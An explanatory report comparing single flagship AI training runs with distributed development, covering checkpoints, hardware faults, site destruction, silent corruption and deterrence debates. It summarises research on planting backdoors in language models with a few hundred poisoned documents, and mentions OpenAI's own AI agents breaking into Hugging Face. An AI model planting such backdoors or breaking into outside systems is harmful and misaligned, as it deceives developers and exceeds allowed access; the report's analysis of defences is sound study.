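# Single large training runs versus distributed AI development: exposure to sabotage and disruption

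## What is the difference between monolithic and distributed AI development?

In monolithic AI development, most progress depends on one flagship training run, the largest a developer has under way and the one meant to produce its next leading model. A training run is a continuous process, lasting days to months, in which a large set of chips adjusts the numbers that make up a model. In diversified development, the work is spread across many concurrent runs and experiments, none of which is indispensable. The choice between the two affects how much a developer stands to lose from an accident, an attack or a forced halt, and how much a rival could gain by causing one.

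Flagship training runs have become very large. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The alternative to such a run is harder to define, because "distributed" can mean many separate runs, one run spread over several data centres, or one run on machines that volunteers contribute. Knowing what a developer does between the first idea and the finished model helps to tell these apart.

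### From small experiments to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that current AI models are neural networks, whose weights are the strengths of the connections between nodes. Training adjusts these weights in stages, and each stage starts with the weights produced by the previous one. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this as a sequence of phases in which the weights for phase i start from the result of training on all data up to phase i − 1. A developer that loses the output of an early stage therefore loses the starting point for every later stage, and a fault introduced early can persist into the finished model.

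Developers rarely publish the whole chain. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) published it for six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 379 billion weights.

Work on the flagship model began with small experiments. Pre-training consumes most of the computing power, so the team first settled the main decisions on models small enough to train many times. One was the batch size, the amount of text that the model processes between two adjustments of its weights. The team had initially aimed for 67 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It scaled that target down for small models of three widths, compared it with a batch half as large, and tried nine learning rates for each setting. The smaller batch cut the final training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent.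 The improvement was smaller on held-out text and vanished at one width, but the team still halved the batch size for the flagship. Such experiments produce a recipe, often a handful of numbers, that remains usable even if the flagship run fails.

Next comes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific text, and acquires most of its knowledge in the process. The K2 flagship was trained for 450,000 steps of about 33.6 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total, in two phases with a change of data between them.

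The system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 1/1,800 of the pre-training run. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights and training state from which a run can resume. A scheduled job copied the finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, outside the cluster. After a machine failure, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint. If the training itself has gone wrong, engineers may need a rollback, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the work done since. Engineers rolled back the K2 flagship 40 times during pre-training. The longest rollback went back 4,217 steps, a little under 1 per cent of the run.

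Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now also go through mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. In this stage, training continues on a smaller and more specialised body of data. For the K2 flagship, mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens and lengthened the text the model can handle at once from roughly 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

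Post-training then improves particular skills. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated office, a verifier scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models separately, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged their weights into one model within minutes and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. All of this took 13.3 days. The project split into separate training runs only at this late stage, and all five started from the same mid-training checkpoint.

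The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when models are run, and less from larger models alone. So a flagship run need not be a pre-training run. For example, the run that OpenAI held back in the summer of 2026 was a reinforcement learning run.

Developers evaluate the model throughout this sequence, which ends with release. A company may sell access to the model and keep the weights private, or it may publish them. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints along with the final weights. Copies that others have downloaded would survive a fire at the developer's cluster.

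### One run or many, one site or many, one organisation or many

"Distributed" can mean, first, that development is spread over many training runs instead of one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small example of this under a single developer, which post-trained two models in parallel with nearly the same recipe. The developer's tools record the full lineage of every training run, so that any researcher in the company can repeat or adapt one.

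In multi-site training, one developer spreads a single run over several data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed training" and trace it mainly to electricity, because the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. Developers did not adopt it to protect against attack. Each site trains a copy of the model on its share of the data, and the copies then synchronise. This produces one model, so it is still one run.

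The number of organisations can also vary. In decentralised training, independent parties contribute hardware to a single run, often connecting it over the ordinary internet. The table shows how freely the three choices combine. The models it names are examples from Kryś and colleagues.

| Runs | Sites | Organisations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One | Grok 3: a single run in a single location |
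| One | Several | One | GPT-4.5: multi-site training |
| One | Several | Several | INTELLECT-1: decentralised training |
| Many | One | One | Fifty experiments in one company's building |
| Many | Several | One | A company that trains different models in different regions |
| Many | One | Several | Two rival developers that rent halls in the same data centre |

A run spread over five sites is still one run, so a mistake in its training code affects all five. The fifty experiments have separate outcomes but share one building and one power supply. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent runs or sites at once, and the event need not be physical. Four of the six K2 models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text, and two pairs among them received identical batches at every step. Corrupting that text could have damaged all four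 models.

Development is monolithic if losing a single training run would eliminate most of the progress the developer expects, however many other jobs are running. This is a better test than counting runs, because every large project includes many small experiments. If all of them serve to prepare one flagship run, the developer still depends on that run.

### Capacity, progress and trust

Disruption can cost a developer three quite different things, and protection against one may do nothing for the others.

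Loss of capacity means losing chips, power, cooling or buildings. It can be enormously expensive, but money and time can repair the damage. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre and move its training elsewhere. Fifty small experiments can be moved to whatever spare machines exist, but a run that needs 100,000 GPUs at once may be impossible to relocate.

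Loss of progress is the loss of weights, training state and experimental results. It can happen with every chip intact, for instance if someone deletes all copies of a model. A developer that stores checkpoints elsewhere can also lose its whole cluster and keep almost all its progress. The weights are the most important part to preserve. For its second phase of pre-training, the K2 Team carried over only the weights and discarded the optimiser state, the running record that guides each adjustment. The run then took 1,000 steps to warm up to its full learning rate again, a small share of the phase's 240,000 steps.

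Loss of trust is less tangible than loss of chips or weights. The developer still has working chips and the weights, but suspects that someone has tampered with the model and cannot rule it out. The usual cause would be silent corruption, meaning damage to data, code, hardware results or weights that raises no error when it happens. Monitoring can detect only corruption that affects what it measures. The system on the K2 flagship checked only the training loss, every 30 minutes, and triggered a rollback when ten consecutive steps all stayed above one threshold and the worst of them crossed a higher one. Tampering that left the training loss in its normal range would not have triggered a rollback.

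The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, is fairly unconcerned about this kind of sabotage. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track performance closely during pre-training and can return to the last good version, even if they notice the damage late. This is persuasive for damage that shows up in performance. To undo a hidden change, the developer must also know which version was the last good one and still have it. The K2 Team deleted older checkpoints over time, generally keeping one for every 5,000 steps. If nobody can date the tampering, the developer loses progress because it has to give up every checkpoint it can no longer vouch for.

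### What "late" means

Late-stage disruption is interruption, corruption or destruction that occurs when most of the work of a training run or project is done. Whether a disruption is late-stage therefore depends on what counts as part of the work.

Because AI development proceeds in stages, a disruption can come late in one stage but much earlier in the project as a whole. In the K2 flagship's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of the first phase, which had 210,000 steps. The run resumed from a checkpoint just before the jump, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same step. The run got past that point only after a deeper rollback, to step 196,000, and further spikes followed within the next thousand steps. This trouble came 95 per cent of the way through the first phase but 44 per cent of the way through pre-training, with mid-training and post-training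 still ahead.

"Late" can also describe a stage in a race between states, which depends on how near a project is to a capability its rivals fear and how close behind those rivals are. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A three-month setback would be severe for a project with a lead of that size, but would hardly matter for one with a lead of several years, even if it destroyed a nearly complete run. A run in its first week could be late in this sense if both sides expect it to produce the decisive system.

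This second meaning matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed condition in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. Dan Hendrycks, one of its proposers, has suggested as a trigger the point when thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research, a process he expects to last months. MIRI objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could possibly react. Their disagreement is about the race and has little to do with how far any particular training run has advanced.

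### Sources of disruption

Most interruptions are accidents. The K2 Team treats hardware faults and failed jobs as routine at its scale, and restarts after them are automatic. Fires, power cuts and programming errors are also accidents. They differ from deliberate acts in that nobody chooses when they happen.

An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, can choose when to act and may know where the copies are. The self-service tools described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* let someone outside the core post-training team run the early post-training stages of a model without coordination. Tools like these make a company less dependent on a few key people, but presumably also put more people in a position to do harm.

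A rival company might want to delay a competitor's release, or to steal the weights without altering the original. A rival state has more options, from covertly interfering with a training run to launching missiles, and may care more about the balance of power than about any product.

The last source of disruption is an order to stop, from the developer itself or from a government. The developer temporarily loses the use of its computing capacity, but nothing is damaged and the weights stay where they were. An order can reach every site at once if they are all under the same authority. It is least effective against decentralised training, because a network without a central coordinator may have no obvious place to intervene.

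In 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back larger RL runs for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Engineers reviewed the affected workloads one by one and decided which could safely resume. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the "largest planned frontier RL run" stayed on hold, OpenAI said, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Outside experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delay to research.

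## What is lost when one large run is disrupted late?

An ordered halt, like OpenAI's in 2026, leaves the weights as they were, but a developer can lose some of the training to a crash, an attack or a hidden fault. How much it loses depends on whether any checkpoints survive, how old they are and whether the developer can trust them.

A made-up example shows how much the losses differ. A flagship run has reached day 50 of a planned 54. It saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes. In every row of the table except the third, it also copies one checkpoint a day to another site.

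| Event on day 50 | Training the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| A machine fails and the run crashes | About 10 minutes on average, 19 at most |
| Fire destroys the site, with copies elsewhere | Up to one day |
| Fire destroys the site, with all copies on site | 50 days |
| Engineers find silent corruption that began on day 30 | At least 20 days |

After a crash, the developer repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. Silent corruption can lose more work, because the developer has to return to the last checkpoint known to be clean, which may be much older. The table leaves out the machines, which a fire would also destroy.

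### Crashes and the checkpoint interval

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that the chips complete each training step together, so one broken chip can stop thousands of working ones. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training a model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or configuration changes, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, failures of the GPUs' main memory 72, and software bugs 54. Automation handled almost all of the interruptions. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

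Saving a checkpoint can pause a run, so very frequent saving is wasteful, but so is repeating hours of work after every crash. The usual compromise is the Young–Daly rule from supercomputing:

best interval ≈ √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures)

The rule minimizes the total time lost to saving and to crashes. If each save takes S minutes and the run saves every T minutes, saving takes up a share S/T of the time. A crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work. With one crash every M minutes, redoing that work takes up a share T/(2M). The sum of the two shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives T = √(2SM).

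For Llama 3, M, the average time between interruptions, was about 186 minutes. Assuming a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5 per cent of its time to saving and another 5 per cent to repeating lost work. Saving once an hour would raise the total loss from 10 to 18 per cent, and saving every five minutes would raise it to 21 per cent.

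Meta's saves were probably quicker than that. Each GPU wrote at most 4 gigabytes, so a whole checkpoint came to at most 66 terabytes. The storage system could sustain 2 terabytes a second, so a save would take about half a minute at most. If each save paused training for only ten seconds, the best interval between saves would be about 8 minutes and the total loss about 4 per cent.

With the 19-minute checkpoint interval, an average crash on 16,384 GPUs wastes about 2,600 GPU-hours of work, plus the time needed to restart. As long as the checkpoints are sound, the loss is the same on day 1 and day 50, so crashes are the one kind of disruption for which lateness hardly matters.

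### Failures on larger clusters

Larger clusters fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) gives a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection, drawn from Meta's production clusters, of about 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 GPUs. Scaling the Llama 3 failure rate in proportion to the number of GPUs gives 23 minutes. These projections are rough because the failure rate also depends a good deal on the particular cluster. The Llama 3 run used sixteen times as many GPUs as the 1,024-GPU job, but its time between failures was still about a third as long.

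Even so, stopping and reloading after every fault would hardly be practical for a run on more than 100,000 GPUs, such as the one behind GPT-6 Astra. With a failure every 14 minutes and a one-minute save, the rule gives an interval of about five minutes between saves, and the run loses more than a third of its time, before counting restarts. The rule is also less accurate when failures are this frequent. Developers can reduce the loss by making saves faster or by keeping the run going while something is broken.

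Google kept the Gemini 2.5 training run going through hardware failures. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model was trained on several pods of 8,960 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in more than one data centre, and failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, the whole job would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines, so three failures an hour would have stopped it for half the time. With a technique called elastic training, the system instead drops the failed group of chips and carries on with the rest. Each interruption stops training for tens of seconds, and the run then continues at about 97 per cent of its normal speed while the failed group recovers.

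The run spent 93.4 per cent of its time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which they failed. Around 4.5 per cent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks that engineers needed to correct problems with the model, so roughly 89 per cent of the run's time went to progress. Problems with the model therefore took up about two-thirds as much time as hardware failures did.

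The share of time spent on effective progress has not always risen as techniques have improved. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google raised it from 85 to 97 per cent on the largest training job for its first Gemini model. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), puts Gemini 2.5 at 93 per cent on a similar measure and at a larger scale. It also describes a further safeguard in Google's newer clusters, where optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips and can replace a broken block with a spare from elsewhere in the cluster. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The company's recovery system detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in that time.

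### Destruction of the site

If fire or a missile destroys the data centre, automatic recovery can't run there, and the checkpoints are of little use until the developer has new machines. Strikes on data centres are a real possibility, since Iran targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes.

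The developer keeps its progress up to the last copy that had left the site. That copy is normally older than the newest checkpoint, because moving data between sites takes longer than writing it to storage next door. A full checkpoint at Meta's upper limit of 66 terabytes would take almost an hour and a half to send over a dedicated link of 100 gigabits a second. The weights alone of a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 0.8 terabytes and would take about a minute. A developer that resumes from weights alone has to rebuild the optimiser state, but the K2 Team's change of phase showed that a run can do that in a short warm-up. Sending the weights often and a full checkpoint occasionally therefore limits the loss without much data transfer.

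A backup copy must also contain the checkpoint named on its label. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a public collection of checkpoints in which files labelled as different early steps of training, up to step 6,300, were identical byte for byte. There were five generations of mirror copies, and a later generation was faulty while the original was intact. The faulty files had plausible sizes and loaded normally. A comparison of hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, exposed the fault. Researchers lost some measurements because of this mistake, but a developer that discovered it only after a fire could lose the run.

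If all checkpoints were on site, the developer loses all the training completed so far. On day 50 of the example, with 16,384 GPUs, that is nearly 20 million GPU-hours. Lateness matters most in this case, because each further day of training adds a day to the loss. The developer keeps its staff's knowledge and any data, code and results stored elsewhere. A second attempt should go more smoothly, because the engineers have already solved many of the problems that forced rollbacks in the first.

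Developers can easily prevent a single fire from destroying every copy of their checkpoints. Like the K2 Team, the developer of the Laguna models stores its checkpoints mainly in S3, Amazon's cloud storage, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. If that storage is away from the cluster, destroying every copy would probably take someone with the authority to delete them.

### Hardware errors that raise no alarm

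Copies on another continent do not protect against silent corruption, because copying transfers the corrupted weights. Saving more often does not help either, because every new checkpoint contains the damage.

Silent corruption by faulty chips caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, or one every nine days. Google expected such corruption to affect training of the first Gemini model every week or two. These are the cases that engineers noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that the reported incidents understate the damage, and cites evidence that permanent GPU faults can distort a model's weights while the training loss looks normal.

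In the most realistic experiment, Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) used 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference between the results came from the faulty hardware. The errors varied greatly between machines and came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. Within a single training step, they distorted the gradient, the computed direction in which to adjust the weights, by at most about 5 per cent. Over many steps, the pre-training loss stayed close to that of the healthy machine, but the weights drifted towards a different solution.

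This drift often did little harm. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. But on some machines the loss spiked during fine-tuning, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately injected errors while training two small models, of 124 and 135 million weights, so that they could control where and when faults occurred. In 1 per cent of the training steps, they corrupted 100,000 values in one part of the calculation, then compared the largest jump in the loss with the difference that remained at the end. Faults in most parts of the forward calculation, in which the model makes its predictions, caused a visible jump that later faded. Faults in the part that determines how strongly each token influences the others barely moved the loss at first but left the largest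 lasting damage. Alarms that respond to sudden jumps can therefore miss the most damaging faults, at least in models of this size.

The developer of the Laguna models had such a case. One machine produced corrupted arithmetic that led to enormous gradients in one run, after causing only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. Engineers isolated the machine, and training continued after a short period of correction.

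That company now periodically compares hashes of the weights held by different groups of machines. Each group should apply the same updates, so any difference points to a fault. The comparison also exposed several programming errors. Google repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results chip by chip, which lets engineers find a faulty machine within minutes. On earlier large runs, this could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, they repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps on suspicion, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700.

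Quick detection shortens the rollback. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing only the latest step was enough to limit the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. But this works only if the step looks suspicious. ByteDance's system watches for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradients, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* notes that by then the fault is already corrupting the training. Google's latest chips go further by repeating random samples of their own calculations when idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this has consistently found defective chips that every other test had missed.

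When the effect of corruption appears only weeks later, engineers have to work out how far back to go. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes rollback in such cases as "long-range" and "unreliable". If engineers know only that the corruption began between day 20 and day 30, they must return to day 20. They also need a checkpoint from that time, but keeping every checkpoint can take too much storage. Saving one every 19 minutes for 54 days produces about 4,000 checkpoints. At 66 terabytes each, they would exceed the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta built for Llama 3. Keeping one a day would use a small fraction of that space and add at most a day to the rollback.

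### Poisoned training data

An attacker without access to the developer's machines can try to corrupt a model by planting text on the public web in the hope that it enters the training data. Comparing hashes between machines does not reveal this, because they all correctly apply the same bad update. Repeating the training step does not reveal it either, because the result is the same.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The work came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, and included the largest pre-training poisoning experiments up to that time.

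The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

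The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The team measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

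In further experiments, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The poisoned models still did well on ordinary benchmarks, so normal testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

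The study tested only narrow, easily measured backdoors, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. Its largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, far fewer of each than the K2 flagship. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model of K2's size. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and additional training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attacker also has to commit to the documents in advance, and the developer can then filter its data before training.

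The study also did not show that a few hundred documents can make a model generally worse. Help Net Security goes further than the evidence when it concludes from the study that targeted poisoning is a low-cost way to sabotage a rival. A model with a dormant backdoor still works, and its developer can finish and release it on schedule. The project suffers only once the attacker activates the backdoor or the developer finds it.

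If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random over a 54-day run, the model will typically see the first after about five hours. A developer that found the backdoor late would therefore have to start almost from the beginning to return to the last clean checkpoint. It might accept a later checkpoint, from before the model had seen enough of the documents to learn the behaviour, but only if it knew which documents they were. Otherwise it could continue training on clean data and test whether the backdoor disappears. That might save weeks of work but leave some doubt about whether the backdoor was gone.

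### Can rivals ruin a run, or will the developer roll back?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, write that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume that "competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". David Abecassis disputes this in the essay for MIRI, arguing that developers would notice the interference and roll back, so they would lose some progress at most.

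Abecassis is right about crashes. Large runs survive hundreds of them, and an attacker who causes one more delays the run by minutes. Even doubling the number of failures in the Llama 3 example would do limited damage. The best checkpoint interval would shrink from 19 to about 14 minutes, and the share of time lost to saving and repeated work would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Over 54 days, that is a delay of two or three days, and somewhat more once the extra restarts are counted.

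He is also largely right about sabotage that makes a model visibly worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending models against secret manipulation, consider such attacks relatively easy to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. Experience with faulty hardware partly supports this, since most of the errors that monitoring misses seem to do little harm to the finished model. But in the Laguna case, a defective machine went through several runs before anyone identified it, which is a reason not to rely on this too much.

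Rolling back to a checkpoint does not help a developer that has lost its machines. Here Hendrycks and his co-authors have the better argument if the attacker can destroy enough capacity and the developer cannot replace it in time. They are entirely right about a project whose only checkpoints are destroyed with the site, though the developer could have avoided that by copying them elsewhere each day.

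Their disagreement is hardest to settle when the damage is hidden, because a well-made backdoor causes no drop in performance that monitoring could detect. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe a fictional case in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model, and its developer finds out nine months after the attack on American infrastructure. By then the model has written nearly all new code. Companies and government agencies have to treat every system updated in those months as compromised, so rolling back the training run would be a minor part of the repair.

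An attacker who subverts a model in this way needs it to be finished and widely used, so the subversion does not ruin the project before completion. It could still stop a project if the developer learned of it late in the run and could not establish when it began. A rival that only wants delay might gain by revealing its tampering, or by claiming tampering that never happened. The developer could dismiss a false claim only if it could prove where its data came from and still had checkpoints it could verify. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Engineers could use these to date the damage and return to a checkpoint saved before it, when they might otherwise have to restart training from the beginning.

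## How far do parallel runs and ensembles reduce the risk?

A developer with several training runs under way can lose one and continue the others. This protects well against faults that affect one run at a time but does little against a common-cause failure, and most ways of combining separately trained models into one product require the models to have a lot in common.

### The economics of parallel research

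The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel research around 1960 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells Nelson's best-known example, published in 1961.

In Nelson's example, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and cannot tell in advance which design will turn out well. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the tests show that the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the probability that both are poor is 0.36, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million and the expected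 time to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three the best number.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying the designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, then a second only if the first turned out poor, and a third only if the second did too. This would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore faster but more expensive, and Scherer finds that it is worth more when the benefits of success are large and any single attempt is unlikely to succeed. Working in sequence becomes more attractive when the results of one project improve the next, as when a developer applies the lessons of one model to its successor.

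Nelson's (1959) argument for parallel projects, in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, does not support running several flagships. He recommends parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force seeks a large technical advance, does not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In his example, the Air Force builds several prototypes but completes only one aircraft. In AI development, the closest thing to a prototype is a small experiment, and the flagship run corresponds to the finished aircraft. Some projects have gone further. The Manhattan Project, for example, took several methods of making bomb material into production, but a developer needs a very large budget or a very urgent goal to justify that.

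### Independent and shared failures

Nelson's example also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. For protection against accidents and attacks, almost everything depends on that assumption.

Suppose each run has a 30 per cent chance of failing beyond repair. If four runs fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that a third of the risk to each run, or 0.1 of the 0.3, comes from a shared event that destroys all four, such as corruption of their common data. If that event does not happen, each run can still fail on its own, with a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The chance of losing all four is then:

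0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁴ ≈ 10.2 per cent

| Number of runs | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

These probabilities are invented, but whatever their values, extra runs cannot bring the risk below that of the shared event. In this example, a fifth run would lower the risk from 10.2 to 10.05 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to about 5 per cent.

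In the table, the developer is safe if at least one run survives. But a developer may need all four, for instance because each gives the product a different skill. The chance that at least one of four independent runs fails is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. On average, the developer still loses 30 per cent of the work, as it would with a single run. However, instead of a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, it has a much higher chance of losing about a quarter. This is usually better, as long as the developer can repeat the lost part without touching the rest.

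An attacker who understands the project would aim for whatever the runs have in common. In practice they have a lot in common:

- **Design and code.** The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models of similar design, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that sudden jumps in the loss kept returning after rollbacks. Engineers linked them to extreme values in one type of layer, and two changes to the training method brought them under control. Four runs of the same design would probably all have had this problem, and rolling them back would not have cured any of them.
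- **Training data.** The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that training models of different sizes offers little protection if they all learn from the same text.
- **Cluster software.** DeepSeek uses the same distributed training software for pre-training and post-training. A fault in that software could damage a base model as well as every specialist that developers later train from it.
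- **Base model.** Specialists that start from one checkpoint inherit whatever is wrong with it.
- **Staff and power.** An administrator who can delete one run can often delete the others. Runs in the same building lose power together, a risk that spreading the work over several sites can reduce.

### The price of splitting the compute

With a fixed budget, four equal runs each get a quarter of the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, compute quadruples in log 4 ÷ log 5 = 0.86 years, so each of the four runs would be about as large as a frontier run from ten months earlier.

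The resulting models would still benefit from the latest methods and data, so they would not be ten months behind in every respect. But ten months is longer than the six-month American lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimate. Two runs would mean a delay of about five months by the same calculation. In the example with a shared event, the second run lowers the risk of losing everything from 30 to 14 per cent, and the next two together lower it by only four more percentage points.

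Small experiments avoid most of this delay. If a developer runs twenty experiments, each with 1 per cent of its compute, the flagship run keeps 80 per cent of the budget and falls only about seven weeks behind. The experiments can be this small because they only have to show which method works better, even if the models they produce are far too weak to sell. Other industries do the same. Scherer notes that the chemical company DuPont synthesised 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took only five into further experiments.

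Small experiments preserve only the training recipe, though, and some of it may fail at full scale. DeepSeek, for example, wanted to use hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between a model's layers. The technique had shown promise in improving performance, but training often became unstable when engineers stacked many layers. DeepSeek had to add a mathematical constraint that keeps signals from growing as they pass from layer to layer. A developer that loses its flagship run may therefore lose knowledge that its small experiments never produced.

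### Voting and averaging

A developer that has trained several models but wants to offer a single product could give every question to all of them and take a majority vote. If three models each answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in at most 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of cases. The other two can still answer if one model is lost, and can outvote one that is corrupted. The voting program is a single point of failure, but it is short enough to inspect and easy to replace. However, the developer has to run three models for every answer, and voting fails against a backdoor that all three learned from the same data.

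In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a seed model on mixed text, then made eight copies and trained each on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or web pages. The copies did not communicate while training. To predict the next word, the researchers combined the copies' predictions, weighting each by how well that copy had predicted the preceding text.

With specialists of 1.3 billion weights each, the group reached a perplexity of 13.0 on the fields it had trained on (lower is better), compared with 14.2 for one ordinary model trained with the same compute. In a larger test, 64 specialists performed about as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as many GPU-hours. Splitting the work can thus avoid the ten-month penalty, at least for small models. The comparison favours the group in one way, because eight specialists have about eight times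 as many weights in total as the single model and cost more to run.

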